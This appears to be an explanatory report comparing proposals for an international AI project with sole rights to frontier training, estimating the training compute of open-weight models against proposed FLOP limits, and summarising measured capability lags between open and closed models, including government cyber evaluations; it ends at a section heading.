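# Open-weight AI development by firms barred from frontier training

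## What would a joint project with sole rights to frontier training leave other developers free to do?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through an interface it controls, such as a chat site or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can change a closed model, switch it off or refuse a customer, but it cannot recall open weights that thousands of people have copied.

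Several proposals for governing AI would give one international body, run by governments, the sole right to carry out or license the largest training runs. Other developers could still train smaller models and perhaps publish the weights. How well they could compete depends first on what the rules would still allow them to do.

No joint project with sole rights to frontier training exists, and governments are a long way from creating one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, which was to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that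 humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, as reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). But Trump also told that week's Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes globalist regulation of AI, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* (Veja).

### Training and its measure

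Developers make a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they adjust its weights on very large general datasets until it picks up broad patterns of language, code or images. In post-training, they train it further on far more selective material so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems or does a particular job. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference, which also takes computation but doesn't change the weights.

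Researchers measure training compute, the computation used in training, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP would take sixteen chips two thousand years, or about 117,000 chips a hundred days.

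### Two designs for a joint project

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the stricter design. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty that would make one highly secure facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would require cloud companies, which rent out the computers that most AI firms use, to block any training run above a set size, with 10^24 FLOP as the suggested limit. A footnote sketches a version with two limits. Runs above a "Frontier Threshold" would face domestic reporting requirements and audits, and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default.

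They propose limiting compute because chips are physical objects that officials can find and count, unlike data and algorithms. They concede that compute is only a proxy for a model's capability, and that better training methods weaken that proxy. To compensate, they would lower the threshold over time, so an excluded developer's compute allowance would shrink.

Other developers could still build narrow systems, such as software that reads medical images or detects fraud. It is less clear whether they could train general models below the threshold, because Hausenloy and colleagues describe the ban in one passage as a limit on training compute and in another as a monopoly on research "beyond a defined capability level". *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also proposes MAGIC, does not settle this, because it pairs an exclusive mandate for critical frontier research with a global cap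 on compute. If a firm found a way to train a very strong general model with 10^23 FLOP, it would comply with a compute limit but break a capability limit.

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would restrict outsiders less and is more ambitious for the project itself. He modelled it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the plan and a draft treaty, both works in progress. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and major decisions would need two thirds of the votes plus the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

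The project would contract development out to one or more companies (his examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The excluded developers would include any companies it did not choose, so they could include some of today's leading laboratories, with their staff and customers, as well as smaller firms.

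Under the draft treaty, a training run above 10^27 FLOP in a member country needs the project's approval, and oversight to verify that the developer is not giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". This condition is meant to guard against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster than anyone can monitor. A company outside the project could therefore, in principle, train a very large model for some other purpose, with approval. But MacAskill summarises the plan as members banning all frontier training outside the project. The treaty wording is more exact and probably the better guide, though he does not explain how inspectors would run the check, and it is hard to see how a model that is very good at programming would pass it.

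Countries outside the project can be "in good standing" if they don't attack members and verifiably stay below 10^27 FLOP or get permission to exceed it. They receive a share of the profits and may buy access to the models the project chooses to offer. Members would end all AI-related trade with countries that are not in good standing.

A joint project could also let many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell access to them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises this possibility but gives it little weight. The paper argues that a single Western project would probably do net harm by concentrating power, and that a licence to resell its models protects outsiders less well than real rivals would, because whoever grants the licence can withdraw it.

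### A halt with no joint project

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would instead have a coalition led by the United States and China halt frontier training for everyone. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction, and they want nobody to build it until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. No project would have sole rights to frontier training, although they mention a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt.

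Under the draft, training runs up to 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. It may use only methods from an approved list, so it cannot try new ones. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, though the coalition may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

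### What an excluded developer keeps

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller runs | Free below the threshold; 10^24 FLOP suggested | Free up to 10^27 FLOP | Free up to 10^22 FLOP, supervised up to 10^24 |
| Existing models | No rule | No rule | Use stays legal; further training up to 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips | Export controls against states that stay out or break the rules | Right to buy frontier chips goes to member countries | Up to 16 H100s without monitoring |
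| Staff and research | Limits on the consortium's own staff | No rule | Limits on research into better general training methods |
| Publishing weights | No specific rule | Rule for the project's own models only | No rule in the articles on training, chips and research |

The MIRI draft differs most from the other two on research. It would restrict work on methods that make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and would forbid people to fund, teach or publish any research it prohibits. Officials could interview researchers and track where they work. The draft's reasoning is that better methods would otherwise undo a limit on compute. MacAskill's treaty has no such restrictions, and the earlier doubt about capability applies again to MAGIC. A developer excluded from a joint project would therefore probably still be free to research better methods, which are its best means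 of getting more out of a fixed compute allowance.

Outside firms would lose people who do that research to MAGIC and could not hire them back. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium to attract the world's top talent with money and exclusive resources. Its scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements, and non-compete clauses would keep them from similar AI work after they left. Outside firms also could not count on learning from the consortium's results, because it would vet its research before sharing it. One reason for the vetting is that a method for getting the same capability from a smaller model could also make the largest models stronger.

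Access to chips might constrain firms before the training limit does. Forethought's draft treaty lists the ability to buy H100s or better as a benefit for members, but not for non-members in good standing. A firm in such a non-member country might be free to train up to 10^27 FLOP but have no lawful way to get the hardware. Chinese developers already face a milder form of this constraint. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again in November 2026, and that the new rules cover chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Under the MIRI draft, a firm could own as many chips as it could buy through approved sales, but it would have to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, where it could run existing models for its customers.

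Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use because they think it is infeasible to stop people from running them. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. They do think large-scale retraining of these models can be prevented, which is why they set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

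The proposals are least detailed on whether other developers may publish weights. Hausenloy and colleagues list "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else" among MAGIC's core features but do not specify a rule. The phrase could mean that nobody may publish a strong model, or only that nobody outside MAGIC may make one. MacAskill treats releasing the project's own weights as a major decision. His treaty also requires that nobody could realistically alter the project's models into unsafe ones, which would be a hard requirement to meet for a downloadable model. He proposes nothing for outsiders' weights. The MIRI draft's articles on training, chips and research do not forbid a developer from publishing a model it was allowed to train.

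On a plain reading, then, an excluded developer may publish the weights of a model it trains below the threshold. Neither joint-project proposal explains whether a second firm that trains the published model further must add the first firm's FLOP to its own. If it does not have to, several firms could train the same model in turn, each staying under the limit, and produce a model trained with more compute than any of them could lawfully have used alone.

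### What "competitive" can mean

People who ask whether open-weight models would stay competitive may have any of three things in mind.

One way for open-weight models to be near the frontier is in capability, meaning that the best of them can do about what the best model anywhere can do, or could do some months before. Under a joint project, this depends as much on the project's progress as on its rivals'. MacAskill's project would try to increase its lead with much larger training runs. MAGIC would begin by looking for provably safe versions of existing systems, which at the time meant GPT-4, and would stop if it found none, so its frontier might not advance for years while outsiders caught up.

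A model well behind the frontier may also be good enough for most paying uses. An insurer needs a model that sorts claims reliably and cheaply, and has little reason to pay extra for one that can prove theorems. However, the developer would also have to compete with the project for customers, since MacAskill wants countries in good standing to have cheap but restricted access to the project's models.

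The last meaning is being able to fund the next model. The money for chips, staff and failed experiments has to come from sales, a parent company's other business or a state budget. Publishing the weights makes this harder because other companies can run the model and sell access to it without paying the developer, unless its licence forbids that. A developer could have an excellent, widely used model and still be unable to fund its successor. This would take a while to show, because the published model would stay in use after the money ran out.

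## Which open-weight models would fall below the threshold?

The proposed bans on outside training start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Most of the best-known open-weight models fall within that range, so whether an excluded developer could lawfully have trained them depends on which threshold governments chose.

### The proposed limits

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international control of AI and found that four set compute limits. One is the MIRI draft. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The remaining four focus on verification and don't specify a limit. The table below adds the two designs for a joint project.

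| Proposal | Permission or monitoring from | Ban from |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| MAGIC | No fixed figure | 10^24 FLOP (suggested) |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | 10^25 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Intelsat for AGI | 10^27 FLOP | No fixed figure |

Miotti also co-wrote the 2023 MAGIC proposal. The ban he proposed later starts at a compute threshold a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, but developers would need a licence from 10^25 FLOP upwards.

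Scher and colleagues give two reasons for setting their ban threshold so low. Nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They also expect methods and data to improve before an agreement takes effect, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP then would be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same compute today. They treat the number as a starting point that negotiators could change.

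One of these numbers, 10^25 FLOP, already has legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more compute than that counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer takes on extra obligations, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains. The Act doesn't forbid anyone to train such a model, but because of it, developers who sell in Europe have already had to work out whether their models exceed 10^25 FLOP.

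### How to estimate a model's training compute

Few developers publish the compute behind a model. Outsiders can usually estimate it from two numbers, the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from, with the formula

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

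The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token. Reading a token and predicting the next one takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it consists partly of many sub-networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. According to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), about 37 billion parameters are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. So

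C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has no experts to choose between, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total. DeepSeek saved compute partly by using few parameters per token, so anyone applying the formula has to count only the active parameters. Counting all 671 billion would give an estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which is eighteen times too high and would make a model well below a 10^25 limit appear to exceed it.

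The formula is rough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, puts the constant between 5 and 8 for most language models and uses 6. For DeepSeek-V3, that range gives 2.7 to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The uncertainty doesn't change which of the proposed limits the model would exceed, because the limits are at least a factor of ten apart, but it could change the result for a model close to a limit.

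A larger problem is that the formula leaves out most of what developers now do after pre-training. One example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's post-training involved first training nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then training a single model to reproduce what the nine could do. An agreement would have to specify whether the compute for the nine teachers counts towards the limit on the final model, and developers would have a strong interest in excluding it.

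Even small models can take a surprising amount of compute to train. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to a range of open models, including Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. This model has only 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula, so a ban at 10^24 would have ruled it out. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on the same amount of text, would have been allowed at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

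### Open and closed models against the limits

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes compute estimates for many AI models and labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It also combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months later, scores 158. The scores are uncertain by several points either way; Epoch's range for Kimi K2.5 is 145 to 155.

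The models below are in order of training compute.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | Open | Jul 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | Confident | 113 |
| Phi-4 | Open | Dec 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | Confident | 131 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | Apr 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 133 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 133 |
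| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Jan 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Confident | 140 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | Dec 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open | Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | Apr 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | No score |
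| Mistral Large 2 | Open | Jul 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 128 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | Feb 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 129 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| Grok 3 | Closed | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | Feb 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 138 |
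| Grok 4 | Closed | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |

The estimates for the closed models are less reliable, and the two speculative ones, for GPT-5 and Grok 4, could be far off. Epoch gives no compute figure for the newest closed models in its data, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Even so, compute is a poor guide to capability when models come from different years. xAI trained Grok 3 with about sixty times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out eleven months later and scores nine points higher.

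**A ban at 10^27** would have allowed every open model in the table. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, used about a twenty-sixth of the limit. The ban would have allowed the closed models too, if Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is right to within a factor of two. So if a joint project had reserved only runs above 10^27 for itself, on these figures anyone would have been allowed to train any model the industry produced up to the summer of 2025. Under the proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre, open-weight developers would need a licence at 10^25, long before they reached the ban, and much would depend on whether the licensing authority let them publish the weights.

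A ban at 10^25 FLOP would have stopped two of the thirteen open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. Both date from July 2024, and several models that used less compute have since outscored them. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the threshold, a margin much smaller than the estimate's uncertainty. Under the formula 6ND, where N is active parameters (49 billion for this model) and D is training tokens, the estimate corresponds to about 33 trillion tokens. If the constant were 8 instead of 6, the same model would come out at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and be illegal. Inspectors couldn't settle a case like that with 6ND and would need the developer's records of its chip use.

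**A ban at 10^24** would have blocked eleven of the thirteen open models in the table, including every one from 2025 or later. Scher and colleagues, who chose this threshold, note that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are only slightly above it. The two models below it are Llama 2-70B, which is obsolete, and Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 has an ECI of 131, which is 17 points below Kimi K2.5, or about twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It scores five points above the original GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with more than twenty times as much compute.

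Phi-4 may be good enough to serve a government or national institutions. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, a study of whether Brazil and Mexico could train their own models, takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well short of the frontier, as the minimum for such a model, which would make a 10^24 limit too low even for modest ambitions. That minimum was probably already too high, because the study based it on DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, and Phi-4 comes within two points of DeepSeek-V3 on the ECI with less than a third of the compute.

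The permission tier in the MIRI draft covers much smaller models. Epoch estimates that Microsoft trained Phi-2, a small model from 2023, with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice the level at which the draft requires approval. In practice, anyone training a general language model from scratch would need the inspectors' consent. Existing models would stay in use, so the ban would apply to their successors.

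Developers built these models when no limit existed. If Meta had been required to stay below 10^25 FLOP, it would have planned a model with fewer active parameters than Llama 3.1 405B or trained it on less text, and would have lost some capability but not all of it. The number of models that fall below the threshold therefore understates what excluded developers could have made.

### Newer open models

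Epoch's data shows no compute estimate for several open models of 2026, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. For Kimi K3, it is possible to get some way with the formula. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which calls it the largest open-weight release to date, 104 billion of them are active for each token. genaiassembling gives no token count in its account of the technical report. But at 104 billion active parameters, pre-training passes 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens:

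10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13

Sixteen trillion tokens is about what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and less than half of what Alibaba used for the small Qwen3 models. Moonshot very probably used more for Kimi K3. If it used 33 trillion, the number Epoch's estimate implies for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would have required about 1,600 trillion tokens, far more than Moonshot could have used.

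If that is right, a 10^25 limit has started to matter again. Between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2026, the strongest open models with a compute estimate in Epoch's data were all below it, so the limit would have restricted open-weight developers little. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot argues that open developers have put their effort into post-training models of about the same size, and that the gap to the best closed models will widen unless they also scale up pre-training. Moonshot was promoting a very large model at the time, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Still, an excluded developer that agreed with Moonshot would find a ban at 10^25 much more restrictive than it would have been for the earlier models.

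### What a run at each limit takes

We can convert FLOP into chips and money by assuming that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP per second with the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so we assume they average 40% of that peak. One chip then performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours.

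| Training compute | Chip-hours | Rental cost | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7,000 | $14,000 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | $1.4 million | 290 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $14 million | 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $140 million | 29,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 700 million | $1.4 billion | 290,000 |

On the same assumptions, DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $4.6 million to train and Llama 3.1 405B about $53 million.

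The training times that Scher and colleagues give for sixteen H100s imply about 990 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, two and a half times the rate assumed here. At that rate, each run would need only about two fifths as many chips. That speed is feasible with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

These costs cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, failed runs, data or salaries. A limit on the size of each run also doesn't limit how many smaller runs a developer makes in preparation. A rich developer could spend many times $14 million working out how to get the most from a single 10^25 run, so developers with the same legal allowance might end up with very different models.

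A well-funded university department could pay for a run at 10^24 FLOP, so a limit at that level would restrict nearly everyone who wanted to train a general model. Very few organisations could spend $1.4 billion on one run, and fewer still would then give the weights away. So if the limit were 10^27 FLOP, an open-weight developer would run out of money or chips well before reaching it.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit computing speed, and in *A Narrow Path* the speed limit may matter more than the limit on total compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* would ban anything faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, which is about 10,000 H100s at full speed. If that applies to the cluster that trains a model, and the chips average 40% of their maximum speed, a hundred-day run could reach only about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is slightly less than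 Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and reaching the nominal limit of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly eight years. The speed limit in *Keep the Future Human* is ten times higher, so a developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in a little under ten months.

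## How far behind closed models are open-weight models now?

The best open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed models by between two and eight months, and most estimates from 2026 fall between four and seven. Some of that spread reflects real differences in what the open models are good at, but a good deal of it comes from how people measure the gap.

### Months and points

The gap between open and closed models can be measured in time or in score. The capability lag is the time since closed models were last no better than today's best open model. The points gap is the difference between the best closed and best open scores on the same day. Six models from Epoch AI's data are enough to calculate both.

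| Model | Weights | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Closed | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 Apr 2026 | 159.4 |

Suppose these are the only models and the date is 30 April 2026. The points gap is 159.4 − 151.6 = 7.8. The lag runs from the last day Kimi K2.6 would have beaten every closed model. That was 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag is 164 days, or a little under five and a half months.

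The lag and the points gap can change independently. If nobody releases a model for a month, the lag grows by a month and the points gap stays the same. If a closed laboratory releases a much better model, the points gap jumps overnight and the lag doesn't change. The lag measures how long a closed model's abilities stay out of general circulation, and the points gap is the measure to use when choosing between two models today.

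### General capability

Epoch AI has compared open and closed models twice using the ECI. For January 2023 to October 2025, it found that open models lagged by an average of 3.5 months, rounded to three in its headline, and 7 points. The 90% confidence intervals were wide, at 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. The extra half month is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

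The two figures for 2026 seem inconsistent. Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, closed models would take 6.4 to 6.9 months to gain 8 points, not four.

The explanation is Epoch's rule for when an open model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch draws many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculates every model's score for each sample. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counts it as caught up. Epoch makes no such allowance when it calculates the points gap. When Epoch instead requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months, close to what the trend implies.

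The allowance can shorten the lag a lot. In the example above, if Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the samples, the last day on which it was level with the frontier would be 4 February 2026, just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The lag would fall from 164 days to 85. Epoch uses the rule because a model that scores half a point less than another may not be worse. But the rule can only favour the open model, and the less certain the scores are, the shorter the lag it produces. Six months is the better figure to compare with estimates that match scores without this allowance.

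The newest such estimate, from December, is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It measures each major open model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, but the lag had grown to 93 days, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points to Kimi's 337. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 175 days behind on its release.

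Raschka measures an open model's lag on its release day, when the lag is shortest. Epoch averages the lag over every day in the period, including weeks without new open models, so its estimates should be longer than Raschka's for the same models.

Estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models vary widely by method. According to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*, Epoch estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind, and Llama had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka counted the same model as 71 days behind at launch. Epoch's later ECI scores put it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. These results conflict less than they appear to, because closed models improved little on the ECI over the preceding period. GPT-4, released in March 2023,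 scored 126, and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, scored only about 128. When the frontier moves that slowly, a difference of a point or two in an open model's score can change its estimated lag by most of a year.

#### CAISI's tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, runs its own tests instead of collecting other people's results. It combines them with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The chance p that a model solves a task is

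p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fits both to the results of 35 models, so solving a task that other models fail raises a model's ability estimate more. CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

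GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places it level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it six months behind. These results don't reliably show that the gap narrowed by two months between April and June, because the DeepSeek evaluation included ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly, and CAISI's published results for GLM-5.2 leave that test out.

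#### Models that people can run themselves

In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data from the research nonprofit METR on how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. But an earlier edition also reported open models losing ground. Closed models' average lead across benchmarks fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then grew again to 3.3 points, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

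Nearly all these estimates are for the largest open models, which few people can run on their own machines. People who are limited to smaller open models are further behind. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for it lists at least 64 accelerator chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) scored 23 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's GPU match the frontier within a year.

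### Cyber capability

Governments have tested open models most closely on hacking. They treat the lag between open and closed models as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks range from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need over ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

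UK AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network without help. The exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then.

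UK AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models from January to September 2025. It warned that this estimate didn't show whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

The next open model to be a candidate for the lead did not match it. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported these results:

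| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones": average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones": attempts completed, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| ExploitBench: full control of the target program, out of 41 flaws | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The test also gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, and they could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 had clearly overtaken the best open model of June but was still far behind the closed models of the spring.

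In October, Epoch published a cyber version of its index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the top open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of UK AISI's range. The lag may have grown again after the April jump, but comparing the two figures can't establish this because Epoch and UK AISI use different tests.

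### What could bias these figures

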